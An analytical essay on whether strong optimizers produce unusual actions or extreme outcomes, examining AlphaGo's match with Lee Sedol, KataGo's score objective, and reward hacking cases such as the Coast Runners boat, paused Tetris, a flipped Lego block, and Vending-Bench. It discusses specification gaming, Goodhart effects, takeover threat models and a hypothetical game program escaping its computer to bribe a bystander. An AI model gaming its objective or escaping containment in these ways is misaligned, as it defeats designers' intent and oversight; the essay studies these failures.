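# Unusual Moves and Extreme Outcomes: What Game-Playing AI Shows About Strong Optimizers

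## Two claims about strong optimizers: unusual actions and extreme results

An optimizer is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on some objective. The objective is the quantity that people built or trained the system to make large, such as the probability of winning a game of chess. Chess engines are optimizers, and so are route planners, since minimizing minutes or cost is the same task with the sign reversed. According to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the standard model of AI since the field began has been to fix a known objective and build a system to optimize it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) expects this model to become untenable in real-world use because it is so hard to specify an objective completely and correctly.

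Many arguments for catastrophic risk from AI start from that difficulty. Their proponents claim that if the objective is incomplete, a strong enough optimizer will find a weird, extreme solution that scores well but that nobody wanted. They often point to game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, whose moves astonished experts.

The phrase "weird, extreme solution" combines the claim that the optimizer acts in ways people would not with the claim that the world it produces is extreme. Either can be true while the other is false, so evidence of strange behaviour supports a prediction of extreme results only if something connects the two.

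### Actions and outcomes

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the usual vocabulary. An objective function assigns one number to each choice, the feasible set contains the allowed choices, and solving the problem means finding a feasible choice that no other feasible choice beats. The same mathematics applies whether a choice is a motor torque, a plan for the whole day or a finished state of the world.

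That indifference is unhelpful for the present question. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) avoids it by treating policies, which are rules for acting, and outcomes as two separate sets. An environment gives ρ(o | π), the probability that outcome o happens if the system follows policy π. The paper calls an objective "consequentialist" if it scores only outcomes and "deontological" if it scores the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people.

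A consequentialist objective gives two policies the same score if they have the same outcomes, even if one acts strangely. This is one reason to expect strong optimizers to use atypical means, which are actions that competent people would rarely choose in the same situation.

*Vingean uncertainty*, a wiki article named for the novelist Vernor Vinge, gives another reason. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as it did by making those moves. So its programmers could not foresee its moves, though they could foresee that it would play to win. The article compares Deep Blue with an imaginary "RandomBlue", which picks each move at random using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer has the same expectations about each machine's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

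This argument is good but narrow. It concerns how well people can predict actions, and a move can be hard to predict simply because the player had six sensible options. The argument gives grounds to expect a win, but not an unusual kind of win.

### What "solution space" means

The worry is best known as edge instantiation, a term from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Edge instantiation*, he defines it as a problem for advanced agents: for most utility functions people might formalize or teach, the maximum lies at an edge of the "solution space", and that edge is a "weird extreme" from a human point of view.

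The article uses "solution space" to mean both the space of plans and the space of resulting worlds. Its main example begins with the researcher Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would instead fill all the space it could ever reach with microscopic smiley faces, since making each face as small as possible yields the most faces. In this example, the resulting world is at the edge of the solution space. Elsewhere, the article discusses an agent whose score is only ever 0 or 1 and warns about an extreme strategy for making the 1 more certain, which puts the plan at the edge.

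*Unforeseen maximum*, the wiki's entry on the broader problem, is more about plans than outcomes. It describes a programmer who considers some policies, finds the highest-scoring one pleasant, and overlooks a policy that scores higher still. Its example comes from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested in 2009 that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing sensory data and expected art and science to follow. Yudkowsky objected that the system would do better by building a device that encrypts long regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. That is a bizarre way to satisfy a love of knowledge, but one such device would change the world very little. The outcome becomes extreme only if the system builds as many as it can.

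*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) gives the clearest argument about extreme results. When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution.

An optimizer will move a variable that is missing from its objective if that variable is tied to something the objective does mention. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the tie is a shared resource. A person values several attributes of the world, a constraint forces trade-offs among them, and a robot receives an objective that mentions only some of them. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its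 minimum, lowering it a little would free some of the resource, and the robot could raise its score by spending that on an attribute in the objective, so it would not have finished optimizing.

Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the system maximizes only revenue plus engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total utility of about 14.1. An even split of 5 each would have given 20.

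Two attributes have gone to an extreme, and the overall loss is about 30%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Their stronger theorem, in which optimization pushes utility below any given level, requires an unmentioned attribute that can fall far enough. It also requires a technical condition that rules out cases where some attribute goes to infinity while utility holds up. How bad the outcome is depends on how far the unmentioned attributes can fall.

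### A delivery planner

Suppose a planner controls a van on a 20-kilometre route and minimizes travel time. It may choose any steady speed *v* from 30 to 120 km/h, and the trip takes 1,200/*v* minutes, which is 40 minutes at 30 km/h, 20 at 60 and 10 at 120. Each extra kilometre per hour saves time, so the fastest allowed speed, 120 km/h, is optimal. The objective omits noise and crash risk, though both depend on speed, and a van at 120 km/h has four times the kinetic energy it has at 60. If the road runs through a town, this is an extreme outcome, meaning a state of the world in which something people care about lies far outside its normal range.

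A different planner must keep to 50 km/h but can choose the route. After a long search, it finds an 18-kilometre back road, past a quarry and through a ford, that no local driver would think of using. The parcel arrives in just under 22 minutes, compared with 24 by the main road. The route is atypical, but someone who saw only the delivery would notice nothing unusual.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an unexpected strategy does not imply an unacceptable outcome. The strategy may meet both the formal criterion and the intended one, or it may exploit something the formal criterion left out, so each case has to be examined.

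An optimum at the edge of a mathematical range also need not be extreme in the world. If the fast planner is capped at 50 km/h, its optimum is 50, which is still the edge of the range, but the van drives normally. The trouble at 120 arose because the objective left out noise and danger, and the range was wide enough for that omission to matter. Suppose the townspeople regard the noise and danger at speed *v* as equal to *v*²/360 extra minutes. That is 2.5 minutes at 30 km/h, 10 at 60 and 40 at 120. With these minutes added to the objective, the totals become 42.5, 30 and 50. The optimum moves to 60, inside the range, though the planner is optimizing just as hard as before.

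Testing only at moderate speeds can mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki prove that if the specified score and the human evaluation never differ by more than ε on *any* feasible policy, the optimizer's choice falls short of the best one by at most 2ε, because the score can overrate the optimizer's choice by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε. Someone who tested the van only up to 60 km/h would find the score off by at most 10 minutes, but the optimizer chooses 120 km/h, where the score is off by 40 minutes.

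### Extremal Goodhart, and three things people mistake for each other

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this failure a Goodhart effect, which occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In the *extremal* variety, the worlds where the proxy takes an extreme value differ from the ordinary worlds where people observed the relationship. The proxy may rest on a simplified model that fits the observed range but fails beyond it, as with minutes and the van. The relationship itself can also change. For example, an anemometer pushed past its design tolerance may read too low, so that measured wind speed no longer tracks wind damage as it did.

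Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other varieties: regressional, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for noise; causal, in which intervening can break the causal link between measure and goal; and adversarial, in which another agent can undermine the measure for its own ends. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Garrabrant add that the four tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power, with the extremal variety third and the adversarial last. If so, the absence of these failures in a weak system is limited evidence that a strong system will avoid them.

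What counts as a high level of optimization, though? David Manheim takes this up in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* and pulls apart three signs that are easy to confuse:

- An extreme proxy value is a score far above almost everything else in the space, such as a ten-minute delivery where all other drivers need twenty. Manheim compares it to a very tall, narrow peak, and suspects that whoever lands there has found something strange.
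- An extreme input value is a setting pushed very far up or down, such as the 120 km/h.
- Long search is just a lot of computation, and Manheim is blunt that it does not by itself indicate extremal results. It may only mean that the problem is hard or the search inefficient.

The back-road planner searched for a long time and improved the score by 10%. A chess engine may examine millions of positions and then recapture a knight, as any club player would.

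An optimizer does not have to reach extremes to cause damage either. In Manheim's example, someone wants to fill a cup with water. Overfilling the cup makes it spill, which is an extremal failure. But moving the cup next to a wall to catch more water may break it against the wall, even with very little optimization pressure.

### Four combinations

Means can be typical or atypical, and outcomes ordinary or extreme. All four combinations turn up in everyday life.

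| | Ordinary outcome | Extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical means** | A commuter takes the usual bus and gets to work. | Farmers water their fields from wells, as they do every summer, until the aquifer runs dry. |
| **Atypical means** | A man locked out of his house gets in through the neighbour's loft. | A woman clears a wasps' nest with petrol and burns the house down. |

AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol is an example of an unusual action, like that of the man in the loft. People forget the case of the farmers, where no single act would look odd to an observer. A monitor that watched only for strange behaviour would miss what the farmers were doing.

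An argument for catastrophe has to show that strong optimizers produce extreme results, and unusual actions alone do not show this. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. Its movements would be extremely atypical, but it would only fall over and lie on the floor. The researchers also observe that most recorded cases of reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign.

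Their own result is about extreme outcomes. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies a prohibitive amount of information about what people value. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a severe assumption, and they relax it only by letting outcomes within known groups share a value. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) formulates a related hypothesis, that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. The paper calls this the "weak version" because it applies only in the limit of extreme optimization. It leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and how much optimization "the extreme" would require.

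### Three kinds of limit

When a strong optimizer produces an ordinary result, something may have held the result back. There are three candidates, and they behave quite differently.

A score can be bounded, as win-or-lose is, because no result beats a win. An optimizer with a bounded score may still go to extremes to make the top score more likely. Suppose the fast planner gets one point if the parcel arrives within 15 minutes and nothing otherwise. On a clear day, 80 km/h is enough. But if a level crossing delays the van by five minutes one day in ten, the parcel is on time only 90% of the time at 80 km/h. At 120 it is always on time, since the trip takes ten minutes without the delay and fifteen with it. The planner that maximizes its expected score therefore still drives at 120. Yudkowsky makes the same point with an agent that has to fill a cauldron and keeps refilling it to be surer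 that it is full.

Another approach is to limit the states that the system can reach. If the parcel travels in a sealed tube, it can go at any speed without hurting a pedestrian. Marklund and colleagues measure this with the attainability of an outcome, which is the largest value of ρ(o | π) over all policies π. A ceiling on the score doesn't change attainability, but if attainability is zero, no optimizer can bring the outcome about, however strong it is.

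The rules of a board game don't determine whether it is as closed as it looks, because that depends on what the machine playing it is connected to. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) notes that a novice can't foresee what a chess program will do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The article also points out that every game runs on a computer in the real world. It gives the example of a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that makes a radio out of its own transistors, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent.

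Finally, the limit may be on the actions available, as with a speed governor set at 60 km/h. Such a limit protects the town only if every way of doing the damage requires an action it removes. Having few actions also doesn't guarantee a mild result, since one button on a two-button panel may launch a missile. Conversely, Go has an astronomical number of possible games, but they all end with stones on a board.

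Some designers use a softer version, which makes unusual actions unlikely without forbidding them. *Embedded Agency* discusses quantilization, in which a system picks at random among good-enough actions from a trusted distribution, so that extreme options have low probability. Marklund and colleagues describe developers who train a language model further while keeping it close to its base policy, the behaviour that counts as ordinary. Both methods limit how unusual the system's actions are. They prevent extreme outcomes only insofar as ordinary actions have ordinary results, and the example of the farmers and their wells shows that ordinary actions can have extreme ones.

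Anyone who cites a game-playing system as evidence about strong optimizers therefore needs to answer three questions. How unusual were the actions, compared with what competent people do? How extreme was the result, compared with the normal range of something people care about? And what limited the result: the score, the reachable states or the available actions? The third answer determines how much the other two show about strong optimizers. In a truly sealed environment, a ruthless optimizer and a mild one both leave the outside world unchanged, so an ordinary result outside it is no evidence about which of them was playing.

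## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol: strange moves and ordinary wins

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. At the end, each player scores one point for every grid point that their stones occupy or surround. White moves second and receives bonus points, called komi, to compensate. Komi is typically 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties. The player with the higher total wins, and a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

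AlphaGo had the same kind of objective. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, four games to one. Some of its moves baffled the professional players commentating on the match.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo chose its moves by searching only a tiny fraction of them. The paper covers the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

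The first component is a policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server to predict the human expert's next move. It was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and zero at every earlier step. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

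A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself.

AlphaGo combined its policy and value networks in a tree search. It simulated many continuations of the current game, at each step following the move with the highest *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have already gone through that move. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of earlier visits. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. After the search, it played the move with the most visits.

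DeepMind used the network that imitated people for *P*, although its self-play copy was the better player. The imitating network worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a more diverse set of promising moves. Each search therefore began close to an expert's first impressions, which the simulated results could then outweigh. A move that people almost never play started with a tiny bonus, so the search could choose it only if its results were good.

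### The match and move 37

The five games took place in Seoul between 9 and 15 March. Aja Huang, a DeepMind team member, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board.

| Game | AlphaGo's colour | Moves | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 186 | Lee resigned |
| 2 | Black | 211 | Lee resigned |
| 3 | White | 176 | Lee resigned |
| 4 | Black | 180 | AlphaGo resigned |
| 5 | White | 280 | Lee resigned |

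The famous move was AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2, a shoulder hit. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side toward the centre. AlphaGo played it one line farther from the edge than players normally do. Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, copied the stone onto his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, assuming a mistake. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply.

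By the standard of human play in 2016, the move was a very clear case of atypical means. Google, DeepMind's owner, estimated from its own data that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. About 325 points on the board were empty at that stage, so someone placing a stone at random would have been about thirty times as likely to choose that point as a person trying to win.

Most legal moves in a Go position are ones no expert would make, and nearly all of those are bad. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both rare and good. DeepMind later compared the move with specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving what its designers intended, though AlphaGo's designers did intend it to win.

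In game 4, Lee also made a 1-in-10,000 move by Google's estimate, move 78, which turned around a game that commentators thought he was losing. AlphaGo answered badly when its estimated chance of winning was about 70%. Around move 87 the estimate fell sharply, and until move 101 the program played a string of moves that even beginners could see were awful. It later resigned, as DeepMind had set it to do when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%.

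The unusual moves in the match included a good one by AlphaGo, a good one by Lee, and a series of terrible ones by AlphaGo. AlphaGo won four games and lost one. All five games ended in resignation, so nobody counted the points.

### Winning, and winning by a lot

A year later, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" and does not try to maximize its margin (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). Its training reward also depended only on who won, so a win by half a point and a win by fifty points both earned +1.

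Suppose AlphaGo has to choose between two moves:

- Move A wins by 0.5 points with probability 0.96 and otherwise loses by 10.
- Move B wins by 15 points with probability 0.91 and otherwise loses by 10.

The expected reward is 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92 for A and 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82 for B, so AlphaGo plays A. But the expected margin is only 0.96 × 0.5 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.08 points for A, compared with 0.91 × 15 − 0.09 × 10 = 12.75 points for B. A spectator who judged the players by territory would think AlphaGo had given up most of its lead.

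In game 2, commentators thought AlphaGo's move 167 was a blatant mistake that gave Lee a fighting chance. The professional Go player An Younggil later suggested that such slack moves might be better understood as declarations of victory.

Alex Irpan (2016), an AI researcher who wrote notes after each game, called this "consolidation", meaning that the program gives up some points to avoid the risk of losing more in a fight. He also objected to saying that AlphaGo prefers to win by one point. Its training used only wins and losses, not the margin. If Move A won by 30 points instead of half a point, AlphaGo would still choose it for the same reason.

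People also play safe when they are ahead. According to Irpan, the difference is that people know their estimates are rough, so they want extra points in case they have miscounted. AlphaGo relied on its own estimates and did not keep extra points for their own sake.

The same objective produces very different play from behind. If a loss by one point is as bad as a loss by eighty, a player in a poor position has no reason to keep the margin small. Irpan thinks the most likely explanation for AlphaGo's collapse in game 4 is that its search chose moves that would win only if Lee overlooked something obvious. Lee didn't, so AlphaGo's position got worse, which made another gamble comparatively attractive. Irpan had seen a simpler example in his own work, with a program of this kind playing tic-tac-toe. When its opponent had two ways to complete a line, the program blocked neither and started a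 line of its own, because its only chance was to get another turn.

### Yudkowsky's commentary

Yudkowsky (2016) wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* after game 2 and posted it while AlphaGo was winning game 3. He suspected that the first two games had only looked even. Lee's chances might have been shrinking steadily through small errors that no human could see, while the territory still looked balanced. If so, he argued, the match concretely illustrated several ideas, including edge instantiation.

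He writes at the start of his entry on edge instantiation that extremely optimized strategies may lack features that people consider typical. AlphaGo's play lacked a visible lead in points. A second idea, the unforeseen maximum, describes the same observation from the spectators' point of view. People expected a strong player to build up territory early, but territory was not part of AlphaGo's objective, and the strategy that best met that objective turned out not to include an early lead in territory.

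These claims about play are reasonable, but the entry also states that in many optimization problems the best solution lies at a vertex, a corner of the set of possible solutions. The lack of a lead doesn't make a board extreme in this sense. The boards in question looked balanced to professionals, and a balanced score is near the middle of the possible range.

In his commentary, Yudkowsky compares AlphaGo's patience to that of a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He writes that the maximizer would make no paperclips until it had done all its research and taken control of all nearby matter, and that AlphaGo similarly doesn't need to be ahead on visible points early in the game.

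AlphaGo and the imagined strong optimizer both put off what onlookers would recognize as success until it is advantageous. If we accept the comparison, AlphaGo is fair evidence that a strong optimizer's plan will look harmless until late, which is worrying. But it isn't evidence about how much matter such an optimizer would end up controlling. The claim that it would control all nearby matter depends on two features AlphaGo lacked, a goal that always rewards having more and a world with more to take.

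Yudkowsky hedged his commentary throughout. He wrote that Go is much less rich than the real world and has rules that people fully understand, and that his illustration held only if AlphaGo had really been far ahead in those games. After game 4, he added a note at the top calling the piece "at least partially invalidated" by the way AlphaGo had lost. In a further addition, he said that near-even games might be a quirk of the search algorithm and that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". He predicted that the question would be settled in a few years, once people could analyse debugged and unambiguously superhuman Go programs.

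### Did the margin go to an edge?

A defender of the illustration could reasonably reply that AlphaGo's objective left out the margin of victory, and that a half-point win is the smallest possible. The omitted variable therefore did go to an extreme, much as Russell's argument predicts.

In May 2017, a later version of AlphaGo won the first of three games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point. Hassabis called this "the closest margin possible", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*.

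AlphaGo, playing White, won by half a point. If every point on the board belonged to one player or the other, Ke held 184 points and AlphaGo held 177, which komi raised to 184.5. If Ke had taken one more point from AlphaGo, he would have won by 1.5.

A half-point win is almost exactly in the middle of the possible results. White's margin can run from −353.5, if Black owns the whole board, to +368.5, if White does, so the midpoint is 7.5. Half a point is at an edge only if the range leaves out AlphaGo's losses.

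The record also exaggerates how narrow AlphaGo's wins were. Players resign hopeless games, so only close games are played to the end and scored. A program that would win by fifty points half the time could therefore have the same record. Ke resigned the other two games, after 155 and 209 moves. Fan Hui lost one game by 2.5 points and resigned four. Irpan mentions that observers thought Lee would also have lost game 5 by about 2.5 points if he had played on instead of resigning.

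Still, suppose the tendency is real, as I think the evidence suggests.

 

When Redmond reviewed games that AlphaGo played against itself, he often found that the winning side led by 1.5 or 2.5 points about twenty moves from the end but won by only half a point. Giving up those points did not seem to make the win any safer, since the game was already decided.

One of two processes that could produce such a pattern is the consolidation Irpan describes, in which the program gives up points to make a win more certain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender similarly sacrificed what its objective left out. To the extent that consolidation explains the pattern, optimization reduced the winning margin.

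The other explanation is indifference. When several moves all win for certain, the objective ranks them equally, and accidents of the search determine which one is played. In most positions few moves keep every available point and many give some away, so choosing without regard to points shrinks a lead much more often than it enlarges it. Redmond's endgames look like this. A program that minimized its winning margin would always choose a half-point win over a safe 20-point win, whereas AlphaGo's objective favored neither.

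AlphaGo's objective counted only whether it won, not by how much, but it still had to finish at least half a point ahead to win. The recommender, by contrast, could push diversity and well-being to zero without hurting its score.

The margin has no such floor once the program is losing. Its search can turn a three-point loss into a sixty-point loss without doing any worse on its objective, which ignores the margin. The margin could have become extreme this way in game 4, but the resignation rule ended the game first.

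Lee was no worse off because AlphaGo won narrowly. He received $150,000 for playing and $20,000 for the game he won, and neither sum depended on the margins of his defeats. The rules of Go attach no value to surplus points, just as a chess engine such as Stockfish gets the same result from a checkmate whether it has a queen left or a pawn. Like the speeding delivery van, AlphaGo gained certainty by sacrificing something outside its objective, but it gave up points that nobody needed rather than the safety of people in the town.

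Students of Go have the best claim to have been harmed by AlphaGo's endgames. Those who copy them learn to give points away, which is a bad habit for players who can't calculate as well as AlphaGo.

### KataGo, which counts points

David Wu built the Go program KataGo with those students in mind. It learns by playing against itself, as DeepMind's later programs did, but its objective includes the score. Wu (2019) explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that he included the score to improve the program's analysis of human games and its play in handicap games, where one side starts with extra stones.

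If *x* is the final margin, KataGo maximizes the expected value of two terms added together. The first is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, as in AlphaGo. The second is

*c* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*),

where *b* is the width of the board, 19 for a full-sized one, and *c* sets how much the score matters. Wu used *c* = 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that. At the start of each search, the program sets *x*₀ to the margin it currently expects, so the term rewards doing better than expected.

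The arctangent curve is steep near *x*₀ and flattens out far from it. Wu chose this shape so that KataGo would pick up points in simple and likely ways without chasing huge but improbable gains. A third option, Move C, illustrates the difference when compared with the earlier two. It wins by 200 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses by 5. With *c* = 0.4 and *x*₀ = 0, the three objectives rank the moves as follows.

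| | Win or loss only | Expected margin | KataGo's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | **0.92** | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Move B | 0.82 | 12.75 | **0.96** |
| Move C | −0.80 | **15.5** | −0.82 |

Each objective picks a different move. The program that cares only about winning takes the half-point win. The one that maximizes expected margin takes Move C and loses nine games in ten for the sake of an occasional massacre. KataGo's objective favours the comfortable 15-point win that most human players would want. (The real program works from a predicted average and spread of scores, so these figures are only illustrative. Setting *x*₀ to 12.75 instead of 0 leaves B ahead of A.)

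KataGo chooses Move B, which loses 9% of the time, over Move A, which loses only 4% of the time, so it more than doubles its risk of losing in exchange for points. But the score term always lies between −0.4 and +0.4, while a win and a loss differ by 2, so any win still scores higher than any loss.

Wu's paper also describes a tiny bias in KataGo's training toward passing when passing and playing on would lead to the same score. Without a bias like this, nothing in the objective would make the program stop placing stones once it had nothing left to gain. To correct slack endgame play, Wu put the score margin back into the objective, with a small weight and a curve that levels off as the margin grows.

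Even the crude margin maximizer could at best own the entire board. That would humiliate its opponent but otherwise change nothing outside the game.

### What the later programs settled

Yudkowsky's prediction has come partly true. Later programs support his suspicion that some boards only looked even. A version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against professionals, and according to today's engines, the human was already in a very bad position by the end of the opening in many of them.

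The AlphaGo games give less support to the idea that strong play discards a visible lead. KataGo's objective includes the score, and it is still superhuman. Wu ran three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, and KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games. Wu did not test KataGo without the score term, so the term may make it slightly weaker or stronger. But a program can play at that level while also trying to win by more points, which suggests that AlphaGo gave up points because of its objective rather than its strength.

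The "debugged" part of the prediction has fared worst. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes opponents that researchers trained specifically to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

 

The attack succeeded even though, according to the 2022 paper, KataGo's latest networks had by then trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. Human professionals can also still occasionally calculate better than the best programs in sharp tactical positions. So it is still unsafe to assume, as Yudkowsky suggested doing with AlphaGo, that an odd-looking move by a Go program is always better than it looks.

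Opinions of move 37 have also shifted. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it "decisive" and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. KataGo rates the move as very good, but it rates other moves about as highly and evaluates Lee's reply as good. Its estimate of who was winning barely changes over those few moves. KataGo is a much stronger player than the AlphaGo of 2016, so its analysis of the position deserves more weight than an anniversary essay by the head of the company that built AlphaGo.

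A recent KataGo network also gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before doing any search, compared with 1 in 10,000 for human players in 2016.

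## Coast Runners and a simulated vending business: scores with no ceiling

AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, and it usually did, even when it made strange moves. Other game-playing programs have earned good scores while failing at what their designers wanted. The best-known cases, most famously Coast Runners, date from 2013 to 2017, and the programs were tiny by 2026 standards. The closest current match is Vending-Bench, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to make as much money as it can. Scores in Coast Runners and Vending-Bench have no maximum, unlike AlphaGo's objective.

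### The boat in the lagoon

Coast Runners is a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained a program to play the racing game Coast Runners for points. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earned more reward. They assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

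The program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It didn't finish the race, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

Suppose a race takes 90 seconds and passes 30 targets worth one point each, and the three lagoon targets reappear every 7.5 seconds. In 90 seconds, a circling boat makes 12 loops and scores 36, which is 20% more than the 30 points for racing. A seven-point bonus for finishing would make racing the higher-scoring choice in a 90-second game. In a ten-minute game with the same bonus, the boat would score most by circling for eight and a half minutes before racing, and with no time limit it could keep adding points by circling indefinitely.

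The score in this example can grow without limit, but only at 24 points a minute, and the lagoon looks the same in the tenth minute as in the first. The real boat's score was hardly extreme in Manheim's sense, because its 20% lead was modest and some good human players may well have matched it.

The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, so by their standard the result was still a failure. OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game but worried about the same mistake elsewhere. One remedy it suggested was to have programs learn from human demonstrations. That would work here because nearly everyone tries to complete the course, so a program that imitates people would try too.

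In DeepMind's *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which means giving a learner small rewards on the way to a goal. (According to OpenAI, the points came from the game itself.) They note that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". Ignoring discounting, a potential-based reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where Φ rates how promising each state is. If Φ is the distance covered along the course, the boat gains points by going forward and loses them by going back. The gains and losses cancel over any closed loop, so circling earns no net reward.

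### A paused game and a flipped block

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that played old Nintendo games without being given their goals. From a recording of a person playing, it picked out numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up, then searched for button presses that would raise them further. Tetris ends when the falling blocks pile up to the top of the screen. The program stacked them badly, and just before the next block would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

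Pausing forever is an odd way to play Tetris but not a very ingenious one, since a child might do the same to put off losing. The result was a frozen screen, which is far from an extreme outcome.

The Lego case comes from a 2017 experiment with a robot arm. The researchers wanted the arm to put a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. As Krakovna and colleagues recount, picking up and placing the block was relatively difficult, so the arm turned the red block upside down, which put its bottom face on top.

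If the two blocks are the same size, the bottom face of the upper block in a correct stack is about one block's height above the table, and so is the bottom face of a flipped block. So the arm didn't need an extreme value of the measurement to go wrong. The designers had in effect described two different final states with one number, and the arm reached the easier one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

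They also argue that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. That may be true in general, but the flipped block and the paused game are weak examples, because even a poor optimizer can find those shortcuts. A robot arm too clumsy to stack blocks might still knock one over, and a better arm could have done either.

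### Are move 37 and the flipped block the same kind of thing?

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum according to how correct the specification is. AlphaGo's move 37, their example of a desirable novel solution, is at the correct end, and the flipped block is at the other. They think the same ingenuity produces both kinds of solution, and say they have no objective way to tell them apart.

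Whether a loophole is welcome depends on what the designer wanted as well as on the program. Someone testing a learning algorithm can be pleased that it found one, since the algorithm is meant to find ways to score, while someone who wants a stack of blocks will be annoyed.

But in these two examples, the final result is enough to tell which program did its job, however unusual its method. AlphaGo won the game in which it played move 37, as its designers wanted. The robot's designers wanted a red block on top of a blue block, but they got an upside-down block on a table.

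This check requires the designer to know which final states would count as success, and it works badly when the designer cares about the method. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It may have ended up where a walking robot would have, but its method was a failure because the task was to walk.

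### A vending machine with $500

Money is a natural open-ended score for a business. Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI testing company Andon Labs, introduced a test built around it in *Vending-Bench*. They mainly wanted to know whether language models could stay coherent over a long task made of simple steps. They also wanted to measure how well models acquire capital, because many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI depend on that ability.

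The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It looks for wholesalers on the web, orders by email, sets prices and has the machine restocked. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula simulates customers' purchases. In the first version, a person with no prior knowledge of the task worked at it for five hours and ended with a net worth of $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, averaged $2,218 over five runs, but one of its runs sold nothing.

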